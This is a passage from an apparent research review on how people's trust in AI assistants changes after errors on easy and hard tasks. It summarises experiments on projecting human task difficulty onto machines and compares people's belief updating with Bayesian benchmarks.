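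These tests show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at work. They do not show failures on easy questions, because most people could not draft a research article to the standard of Epoch's staff, even though the task is routine for them. The leading model also changes with the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

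The newest models may now rarely make childish mistakes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced early-access user's impression, not a measured error rate. To check it, someone could test Fable 5.2 and its rivals on many questions that nearly everyone answers correctly, chosen without regard to how models do on them. They could then compare the models' failures on these questions with those on harder questions from the same source.

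## Whether people read too much into easy-task errors

A failure on an easy task can be evidence that a machine is weak, but people may treat it as stronger evidence than it is. Researchers test this by comparing how people react when otherwise similar machines fail at easy tasks and at hard ones.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson ran two experiments in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets distrusted it more than people whose aid missed difficult ones, and they also disagreed with it more on difficult trials.

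In the first experiment, people were wrong to put less trust in the aid that missed only easy targets, because it was the better guide on difficult trials. Its users also became more willing to report a target and did worse overall. In the second experiment, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. Errors on easy trials again reduced trust, and it made little difference whether they were missed targets or false alarms.

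### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

These participants may have assumed that an aid that fails an easy task must be even worse at hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether the same assumption shapes what people expect from ChatGPT, using 414 mathematics questions from an international school test. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly. It got about one in five wrong both among the questions people found easy and among those they found hard.

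The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular questions. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But participants overrated ChatGPT on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones, with estimates of about 90% for the easiest and 65% for the hardest.

Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as those for ChatGPT. However, the most optimistic tenth of this group expected nearly the same pattern as the people judging ChatGPT. The people judging ChatGPT seem to have pictured it as a person who is very good at mathematics.

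To measure the effect of a single failure, Dreyfuss and Raux asked people how likely ChatGPT was to have solved a hard question. They then showed them its answer to a different question, either one of the easiest or one of the hardest, and asked again. Estimates fell further when ChatGPT had failed an easy question than when it had failed a hard one. The fitted results imply an extra drop of about 5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 11 points when people judged another person.

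If people could infer nothing about ChatGPT from how hard a task is for humans, they should have weighed the two failures equally, and the extra 5 points would be an overreaction. Five points is modest, far from a collapse of trust.

The design may have understated the effect. People may generalise more readily between similar questions, and a hard question resembles another hard question more than it resembles an easy one. In their plan for the experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux said they left out predictions about easy questions partly because people's estimates for these were already above 90%. A success could raise such an estimate only slightly, but a failure could still lower it a lot. Without those predictions, we don't know how far an easy failure lowers expectations for other easy tasks, which matters to a user whose assistant has just failed a question about an errand.

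### How far an error spreads

People do not generalise from every answer a language model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions.

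Vafa and colleagues used these judgments to train a program that predicts when people will change their minds. For random pairs of questions, it predicted an average 46% chance that they would after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures don't measure how much people change their minds.

Difficulty seemed to matter too. In one example, a right answer to a basic colour question would probably not change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to, as the ability model predicts. Vafa and colleagues caution that this reading of their examples does not always hold.

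An error on an easy task can therefore lower people's expectations for harder tasks, but they often ignore it when the tasks seem unrelated. The user who stopped giving her assistant spreadsheets because of its car wash answer generalised further than participants usually did from one random question to another.

### Why projection can be reasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux, who do not call projection irrational, show how it could arise from sensible reasoning by someone who knows little about a machine. Such a person has a rough impression of how hard a task is for the machine and a much better idea of how hard it is for people. The best estimate combines the two, and λ is the weight on human difficulty:

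> λ = noise / (noise + spread)

The noise is the variance of the errors in her impression of the machine. The spread is how much she expects the machine's difficulties to differ from people's, also measured as a variance. If the noise is 3 and the spread is 1, λ is 0.75, and she should rely mostly on human difficulty. If experience reduces the noise from 3 to 1/3, λ falls to 0.25.

She could instead ignore human difficulty and learn the machine's record on each kind of task separately. That would avoid the false assumption, but Dreyfuss and Raux point out that it might take longer, and she would miss useful help in the meantime.

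Projecting human difficulty onto a chatbot can also give roughly accurate predictions. Dreyfuss and Raux put the same questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Its accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that participants had expected from ChatGPT. Someone who made the same projection for ChatGPT in 2023 would have been badly wrong about how difficulty affected its accuracy.

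Projecting human difficulty onto AI therefore misleads a user when she assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines as for people, and so underestimates how much an AI's performance varies. This assumption is harder to excuse if she keeps it after seeing many results that contradict it.

### Sixty rounds of feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux next examined whether people who get regular feedback learn which tasks a machine does well. In theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto a machine will never settle on using it only for hard tasks. If it beats people at those, she concludes that it is more able than they are and must beat them at easy tasks too.

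In the experiment, 117 people saw 60 mathematics questions. They gave each one to either a person or an AI and then learned whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should answer ten more questions of each kind. The success rates imply these average scores:

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
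|---|---|
| AI for hard questions, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy questions, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo whose sample answer appeared on screen as if someone were typing it. The others worked with the same AI under the name "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

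The mistake here was too much trust. A user who thinks ability explains everything will trust the AI too much after it succeeds at a hard task and too little after it fails at an easy one. Too little trust can be the worse mistake. Using the AI for everything led to 1.2 fewer right answers than the best choice, whereas abandoning it led to 4.3 fewer.

The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to weaker projection, but their data make this uncertain. Before the first round, the black box group's estimates of the AI's performance were about 15 points lower than the Morgan group's for both easy and hard questions. The gap between estimates for easy and hard questions was 12 points in the black box group and 10 in the Morgan group. If the plainer description had weakened projection, the gap should have been smaller in the black box group.

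Optimism about the AI could explain part of the result. After 60 rounds, the Morgan group still thought the AI was about as good as people at easy questions (71% against 72%), and anyone who believed that had little reason not to use it for everything. But the effect remained after the researchers allowed for initial expectations. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those who expected more of the AI on easy questions also tended to expect more on hard ones, though the link was weaker for the black box.

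Participants in that earlier sample also over-used the black box less, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many seem to have misjudged which questions people found hard, so the researchers told the later participants which questions were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level.

The final estimates also show that people can learn. The Morgan group first expected the AI to do ten points better on easy questions than on hard ones, but ended with estimates of 71% for easy questions and 70% for hard ones. More than half the group chose to use the AI only for hard questions, which people who projected completely would not do. Frequent, clear feedback apparently corrected much of the error, but users of chat assistants rarely get such feedback.

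Successes can mislead users of language models too. People who saw Meta's Llama-2 solve an economics calculation became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs about eight models with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best of the eight for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99%.

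They conclude that people can place too much confidence in larger models where mistakes have serious consequences. But the differences at the 99% level were tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best of the eight models, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392.

### Mistakes that no person would make

The car wash answer got an easy question wrong in a strange way, because a person who misunderstood the question would probably have misunderstood it differently. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this kind of mistake with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that the website's staff have checked. When it errs, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

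The researchers recruited 905 people who had children, were expecting one or were trying to. Each read five real exchanges with Dewey, the first three with useful answers and the last two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person who misunderstood the question might have given. The other saw stranger answers, which earlier raters had judged to be just as useless. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one.

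Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the strange answers, and the estimated chance of a correct answer fell 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange answers, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

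The experiment clearly shows that people react to how strange an error is as well as to how much harm it does. Whether they overreact is less certain. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange answer does not mean Dewey is a poor chatbot, because most of its answers are very useful and its measure of similarity differs from a person's. But a chatbot whose measure differs more from people's will probably choose the wrong answer more often, so strange mistakes could be a sign of a weaker system. Settling this would require comparing several chatbots to see whether those that make stranger mistakes also make more of them.

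### When easy errors did not count for more

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between how much easy and hard errors reduced reliance, although the researchers had expected easy errors to reduce it more. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

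Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with each success earning them 50 cents. Under the rules, they did best by bidding exactly what they thought that chance was worth.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 error in 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 errors in 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 errors in 10 | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

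More errors lowered the bids, as expected. The difference between easy and hard errors was small enough to be chance (p = 0.161).

The result does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Given the margin of error, easy errors could have lowered bids by as much as 3 cents more than hard ones did. Going from one error to five lowered bids by only 6 cents, so a 3-cent difference would equal the effect of about two more errors.

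The bids also varied little with the tool's record. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids varied less than a third as much. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have affected their bids. If the bids barely reflected large differences in the error rate, they could easily have failed to show an effect of task difficulty.

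The hard diagrams were also not very hard for people. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. Most adults could draw either kind, although the complex ones take longer. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, by contrast, about 9% of people missed the mathematics questions in the easy-failure group and 77% missed those in the hard-failure group. Even someone who expects AI to find hard what people find hard might see little difference between failing the two kinds of diagram.

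Averaging the bids could also hide a reaction. If a tool fails only on simple diagrams, a user who notices this should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. These changes could cancel out, so a similar average does not show that people ignored difficulty.

Two other results suggest that easy errors had some effect. Participants answered questions before and after the experiment about how useful they found AI, such as whether it increased their productivity. Their answers became more negative after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Seeing a few failed diagrams apparently changed what they said about AI in general, but it didn't clearly change how much they would pay to use this tool.

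The second result is that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors if those errors were on easy diagrams. After five errors on easy diagrams, they also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely. This fits the formula for λ, since people with only a vague impression of the machine should rely more on how hard a diagram is for humans. But Anthis and colleagues found the pattern in exploratory comparisons of many groups, so it needs a new test.

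Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to see. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In this experiment, the diagrams appeared in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot. Errors that seem random might reduce reliance more, and they propose testing this next.

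### When the inference goes wrong

Whether an easy failure deserves extra weight depends on what other systems the user might have, not only on the one that failed. Dreyfuss and Raux gave their mathematics questions to GPT-4 as well as to ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard. The lines they fitted to the results imply roughly these failure rates:

| Question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9% of people miss it) | 3% | 16% | 28% |
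| Hard (77% of people miss it) | 10% | 23% | 49% |

Suppose a user doesn't know whether she has GPT-4 or ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 is about 5.5 times as likely as GPT-4 to fail the easy question, but only about 2.4 times as likely to fail the hard one. She should take the easy failure more seriously because GPT-4 so rarely fails easy questions, even though ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy barely depends on how hard people find a question. If she might have either ChatGPT 3.5 or Bard, the hard failure is slightly stronger evidence that she has the weaker system (a ratio of 2.1, against 1.8 for the easy failure). These ratios are rough because the published coefficients are rounded.

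Participants who thought less of ChatGPT after an easy failure may therefore have drawn a sound conclusion about what kind of system it was. Their clearer mistake was underestimating it on hard questions. They gave it a 65% chance of solving the hardest ones, but it solved about 80%. The 2006 participants made a similar mistake when they rejected an aid's advice on difficult trials even though it had missed only easy targets.

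A person's performance on easy tasks is usually a safe guide to their performance on hard ones. The same is true of a machine only where people and the machine find the same tasks hard, so the prediction is least reliable for unusual failures like the car wash answer.

A user reads too much into an error on an easy task when she lets it outweigh direct evidence about harder work. If her AI assistant has handled difficult spreadsheets correctly for weeks, and she has checked the results, they are better evidence of how well it handles spreadsheets than the car wash answer is. If she has never tried it on spreadsheets, the error gives her some reason for doubt, but less than the same mistake by a new colleague would.

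## How people's trust compares with an ideal observer's

To show that a user lost too much trust after an error, a researcher has to work out how much trust the user should have lost. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) did this for 240 American adults who worked with a simulated AI assistant.

### Building the benchmark

The researcher begins by measuring what the user believes and how firmly. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked participants how likely the AI was to get the next answer right. They also asked what participants would think after seeing one right answer, and what they would think after one wrong answer. In the counting (Beta-binomial) model, the gap between the last two replies gives the strength of the prior:

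> prior's worth in trials = 1 / (estimate after a success − estimate after a failure) − 1

Suppose a user puts her trust in an AI at 70% now, and says it would be 73% after a success and 63% after a failure. The gap between those last two figures is 10 points, so her prior is equivalent to 9 trials.

Next, the researcher chooses a likelihood, which states how probable each outcome is for a machine of a given reliability. Biswas and colleagues assumed that the AI had one fixed chance of being right throughout a task, so every answer counts equally. The ideal observer's estimate then changes after answer number t by:

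> Bayesian step = (outcome − previous estimate) / (prior's worth + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the ideal observer's estimate should fall by 0.70/10, or 7 percentage points.

Finally, the researcher regresses the actual changes in belief on the Bayesian steps. A slope of 1 means that people update as the ideal observer would. If people typically drop 3.5 points where they should drop 7, the slope is 0.5 and they under-react, which psychologists call *conservatism*. If they drop 14 points, the slope is 2 and they over-react.

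This method sets the strength of the prior from the user's own forecast of how she will react, so it can't detect an early overreaction that she predicted. Suppose she trusts the AI at 95% and says that one failure would bring her down to 60%. The formula gives her a prior worth less than two trials, and when she does drop to 60%, the benchmark counts her reaction as ideal. Her overreaction can be detected only later, because the ideal change in trust after a failure shrinks as answers accumulate. By the tenth answer, a failure should lower an estimate of 95% by only about 8 points.

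### Half the ideal reaction

Participants in the experiment looked for grammar errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

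Over these 7,200 trials, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, with a slope of 0.52. That slope comes from 3,430 of the trials, because many participants' opening answers failed the researchers' checks, for example by implying that an error would raise their trust. When Biswas and colleagues kept more of the data and assumed a prior strength where they could not measure one, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49. Noise in the measured strengths may have lowered all these slopes somewhat.

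People often update their beliefs too little outside AI too. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that participants in a belief-updating experiment acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals, and that they misread 19% of those that contradicted their existing beliefs.

For the dispute over trust in AI, however, the slope that matters is the one for failures. Biswas and colleagues did not analyse failures and successes separately, so a strong reaction to errors could be hiding behind a weak reaction to right answers. How well it could hide depends on how much each kind of outcome contributes to the result. If the ideal observer's estimate is already close to the AI's true accuracy, p, then approximately:

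> overall slope = p × slope for failures + (1 − p) × slope for successes

Across the three tasks, failures account for a little over half of the weight in the overall slope. That slope, 0.52, could reflect slopes of about 0.5 for both failures and successes, or 0.9 for failures and 0.1 for successes. The average reaction to failures could exceed the ideal observer's only if successes left beliefs unchanged or lowered them. General over-reaction to errors is therefore unlikely in these data, although some individuals may have over-reacted.

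Biswas and colleagues suggest that conservatism, the tendency to update too little on new evidence, could explain why a user who sees one hallucination goes on underrating a model after many correct answers. Conservatism could slow the recovery of her trust, but it would also have made her trust fall too little after the hallucination.

*The Belief Update Gate*, a later analysis of the same data, found that participants left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of trials. The slope was 0.494 over all trials but 0.949 in the trials where the estimate moved. The overall slope therefore combines many trials with no reaction and fewer trials in which participants reacted by roughly the right amount on average.

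A participant who reports the same estimate after feedback may have ignored the feedback, rounded her answer, or not bothered to report a small change. A rational participant who updated in her head after every trial but moved the slider only occasionally would produce much the same pair of slopes. Participants were also more likely to change their estimates when the feedback was further from what they expected, so an error by a highly trusted AI is the feedback most likely to produce a visible reaction.

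The changes in belief had only a moderate effect on reliance. The fitted results imply that a 10-point fall in a participant's estimate would reduce the chance that she lets the AI answer from 50% to about 45%, if her confidence in herself stayed the same.

### What carries over to the next task

Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, arguing that the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh.

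Part of the link may reflect stable differences between people, since someone optimistic about AI will tend to give high estimates in every task. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison is weak because each person changed tasks only twice.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Participants' expectations for the next task were 0.088 points higher for each additional point of AI accuracy on the task they had just finished. Expectations would therefore be about 5 points higher after the picture task (90% accuracy) than after the grammar task (30%). Personal optimism cannot explain this difference because the order was random.

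Whether the carry-over is a mistake depends on what the participants could reasonably assume. They knew that the same AI was doing all three tasks, but not that its accuracy on one was unrelated to its accuracy on another. If they thought its accuracy on every task depended on one general ability, they should have let its performance on one task affect their trust in it on the next. A full reset of trust between tasks is the right benchmark only for someone who already knows the tasks are independent.

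### A check that does not need a likelihood

Some tests of rationality don't require choosing a likelihood. They rely on the fact that a rational person cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. If she expected it to lower her estimate, she should lower the estimate now.

For a user who thinks that the AI will be right with probability m, and who does not expect it to get better or worse, this means:

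> m × rise after a success = (1 − m) × fall after a failure

When a learner expects success 95% of the time, a failure must lower her estimate by 19 times as much as a success raises it. The counting model gave the same ratio, but the rule holds for any rational learner, including one who uses a mixture of sound and flawed systems. If one failure would lower her estimate from 95% to 60%, one success should raise it to about 96.8%. If a success would barely change her estimate, her reactions are inconsistent whatever she believes about the machine. The three opening questions that Biswas and colleagues asked are enough to check this.

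The ratio reveals lopsided reactions but not exaggerated ones, because a user who doubled both the rise and the fall would still pass. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for exaggeration. It applies to beliefs about a fixed yes-or-no fact, such as whether a program is flawed. They define two quantities:

> movement = the sum of the squared changes in belief

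> uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

For a rational person, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Suppose she starts at 50% and expects the next piece of evidence to take her to either 70% or 30%. Her movement will be 0.2², or 0.04. Her uncertainty will also fall by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

A user who over-reacts moves her belief too far, and later evidence tends to pull it back, so she changes her mind a great deal without becoming much surer. Suppose her belief that her assistant is flawed goes from 10% to 60%, 20%, 55% and 15%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.69. A rational user who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), so her movement should average 0.09 by the time she learns the truth. Because movement can't be negative, a rational user's can reach 0.69 at most 13% of the time. A group of users with this much movement would be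 strong evidence of over-reaction, though a single case proves little.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others.

At least two biases can make beliefs move too much, so excess movement alone does not show which one caused it. Giving each new piece of evidence too much weight also makes people too certain, while neglecting base rates leaves them less certain than they should be. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that on a natural reading of this bias, a person's beliefs follow the most recent evidence. A user who neglects base rates would therefore lose trust quickly after an error and regain it quickly after a few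 good answers.

The test also needs plenty of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using its standard form only when total movement is at least 3. A rational user who starts with a 5% belief that her program is flawed adds less than 0.05 to that total on average, so a study would need more than 60 such users. The test also cannot be applied directly to estimates of reliability, like those in the 7,200 trials, because the researcher would have to know how uncertain each person was about her estimate.

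### Learning from an AI's confidence

People sometimes learn at different rates from errors and right answers. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, along with the AI's confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

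The AI was right half the time. Depending on the condition, its stated confidence was reasonably accurate, too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence signalled an error. Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55–62% to 86–88% in the first three conditions, and from 42% to 69% in the reversed one. In that condition, 44% of participants did not learn the pattern well enough to exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials.

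Li and Steyvers modelled each participant's belief with the logarithm of the odds:

> log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of its stated confidence

Baseline trust is how far the participant believes the AI regardless of what it claims, and sensitivity is how much notice she takes of its confidence. Both change after each answer in proportion to her surprise, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the chance she had given it. The learning rate sets how large the change is:

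| AI's stated confidence | Baseline trust, after an error | Baseline trust, after a right answer | Sensitivity, after an error | Sensitivity, after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Too low | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Participants changed their baseline trust more readily after errors when the AI was overconfident, and after correct answers when it was underconfident. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the most informative feedback. Overconfidence shows in errors made with high confidence, and underconfidence in correct answers given with low confidence.

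The baseline rates alone exaggerate the effect of errors. Suppose a participant thinks that an overconfident AI is 65% likely to be right when it claims 50% confidence. The sensitivity term is zero at that level, and one error lowers her estimate to 58%, while a right answer raises it to 67%. But when the AI claims 90% confidence, changes in sensitivity also matter, and a right answer moves her belief about that level roughly four times as far as an equally surprising error does. The combined rate is higher for errors only when the AI claims between about 36% and 64% confidence, so the results do not show that confident mistakes had the greatest effect on trust.

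Participants also fell short of the ideal. Someone who knew how the researchers had generated the confidence scores could have been right 97% of the time. The fitted values imply that, by the last trial, participants believed the overconfident AI whenever its confidence score was above about 66%. The best cut-off was 75%, so they still trusted it too much, even though they had learned quickly from its errors at the baseline.

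These participants saw an AI fail in half of its trials. The experiment shows that people can weight errors sensibly when errors are common, but it doesn't show how they respond when an AI with a long record of success makes its first error.

### When the process is unknown

Most laboratory studies of belief tell participants exactly how the evidence is generated, but AI users rarely know this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) notes that when people lack this knowledge, there is no single Bayesian answer without further assumptions. The study's 377 participants looked at 160 photographs, estimated the chance that each person was over 21, and could revise the estimate after seeing an AI's verdict.

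The researchers told half of the participants that the AI recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. A verdict of "over 21" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own. The table compares the average revisions, which hardly differed between the two halves, with this benchmark:

| First estimate, before a verdict of "over 21" | Average revision | Benchmark revision |
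|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | up 29 points | up about 4 points |
| About 45% | up 8 points | up about 24 points |

By this standard, participants over-reacted when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of and under-reacted when they were undecided. But the benchmark assumes that their stated certainty was justified. Their first judgments fell on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the AI. People who had been too sure of themselves may have been right to react so strongly.

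The study also examined whether a seemingly obvious mistake put people off the AI. Participants who had just dismissed such a verdict were 11 points less likely to revise their next estimate. When the researchers compared participants with themselves and allowed for the round and the type of verdict, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.184). Participants still moved slightly less, on average, towards the AI's next verdict (p = 0.021). They never learned the true ages, so they were reacting to apparent mistakes rather than confirmed ones.

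Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, tracked mouse movements in 900 decisions by 50 people to compare responses to human and algorithmic advice. When participants relied on a human's advice, their mouse took a less direct path and they responded more slowly. When they relied on an algorithm's advice, the pattern reversed. Wohlschlegel and colleagues interpret the less direct path as a sign of more extensive belief updating, and suggest that algorithm aversion could come from this asymmetry. The less direct path could also be a sign of ordinary hesitation, and it does not measure how far a belief moved or should have moved.

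### Weak evidence and strong evidence

If people generally under-react to evidence, the heavy loss of trust after a silly mistake is puzzling. One possible explanation is that the direction of the bias depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. People therefore treat it as moderately strong, over-reacting when it is weak and under-reacting when it is strong.

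In one experiment, 500 people learned about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with the reverse. They saw one card and estimated which deck it came from. They over-reacted to the card when the decks were nearly alike and under-reacted when the decks were very different. The same pattern appeared in the prices of sports bets and stock options, and among 500 basketball fans, who made too much of a basket in the first quarter and too little of one in the fourth.

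Earlier experiments of this kind had rarely found over-reaction because they used stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from over-reaction to under-reaction when a card is 64% likely to come from the deck it suggests, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They fitted this formula, in which strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

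> perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The next table applies the formula to errors from earlier sections, on the assumption that people respond to evidence about machines as they do to evidence from cards, however strong the evidence is. The starting probability that the system is weak or flawed is 5% for the car wash and invoice errors and 20% for the other two.

| Error | True likelihood ratio | Perceived likelihood ratio | Correct probability afterwards | Predicted probability afterwards |
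|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash question, if nine in ten sound assistants fail it | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Task whose human difficulty says nothing about the machine | 2.4 | 2.2 | 37% | 35% |
| Task that is easy for people and machines | 15 | 6.5 | 79% | 62% |
| Misread invoice | 50 | 12 | 72% | 39% |

The theory predicts only a tiny over-reaction to an uninformative error. A user who considered the car wash answer slightly stronger evidence than it is would end up 0.3 points too suspicious. She would have to give the error a likelihood ratio of 19 to conclude that her assistant was as likely to be flawed as not. The formula also predicts that people will under-react to the misread invoice, which is diagnostic.

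A vivid error can still cause a large over-reaction if it breaks the theory's assumption that people's estimates of the strength of evidence are imprecise but reasonable. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. A user who doesn't know that most assistants fail the car wash question may treat the absurdity of the answer as a measure of its strength as evidence. Her over-reaction then comes from a false belief about the behavior of sound assistants, and telling her how many of them fail the question should remove most of it.

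Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, explain how such mistakes could arise from limited attention. The strength of evidence usually depends on several features, and people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. If they neglect one feature, they over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, as with the cards. If they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to another feature and over-react to both weak and strong evidence. A user who notices how easy the car wash question looks, but ignores both her assistant's record and the failure rate of other assistants, might over-react for this reason.

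Surprise may also affect whether people over-react to evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, asked people to guess which of several bags a coloured ball came from. With two equally likely bags, people generally under-reacted. With three, most over-reacted, and the over-reaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11. Even with two bags, people over-reacted when the ball was evidence for the bag they had thought less likely.

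Ba and colleagues attribute this to attention. When there are many possibilities, people focus on those that best fit the evidence and neglect the ones in between. An absurd answer may make people think of an assistant that is useless at everything, although one odd weakness in a mostly good assistant would explain the answer just as well.

The two accounts conflict over the misread invoice. The strength formula predicts under-reaction because the error is strong evidence. Ba and colleagues' results point towards over-reaction, because the error is surprising and suggests a flaw that the user had thought unlikely. Experiments with bags and cards can't show which effect is larger when a trusted machine fails.

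### One drop in trust, two verdicts

All the slopes above depend on the likelihood that the researcher chose, so the same response can count as an over-reaction under one benchmark and an under-reaction under another. Suppose a user of the invoice program expects an error rate of 0.35%, sees one error and raises her estimate to 1.5%. Under the counting model with a prior worth 1,000 trials, the estimate should have risen by about 0.1 points, so her slope is about 12 and she has over-reacted. Under the mixture of sound and flawed programs, it should have risen by 3.3 points, so her slope is 0.35 and she has under-reacted.

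Asking her in advance how she would react does not solve the problem, because the two models would then agree about the first answer but could still disagree about later ones. Suppose another user thinks an AI's accuracy on grammar is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. A counting model fitted to her opening answers has a prior with a mean of 60% and a weight of 1.7 trials. After one success and four failures, both models give an estimate of 30%. By then she is almost certain that the AI's accuracy is 30%, so another failure should hardly change her estimate. The counting model's estimate would fall by another 4 points, so if she were judged against it, her correct lack of movement would count as complete under-reaction.

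Some of the conservatism in the 7,200 trials could come from participants who had already decided which kind of AI they were dealing with. The AI was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, so they had good reason to leave the slider alone after that. We cannot tell from the trials how many participants reasoned this way.

### Experiments that could separate the models

A direct solution is to ask users for more than one number. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) shows that researchers can distinguish several updating biases if they measure how people revise a whole distribution of beliefs. A researcher could ask the invoice user to imagine 100 such programs and sort them by error rate. She will put about 95 near 0.1% and 5 near 5% if she has the mixture in mind, or most of them in a single cluster around 0.35% if she has a firm counting prior. The researcher could then compare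 each user's reaction with the ideal reaction for someone with that user's beliefs.

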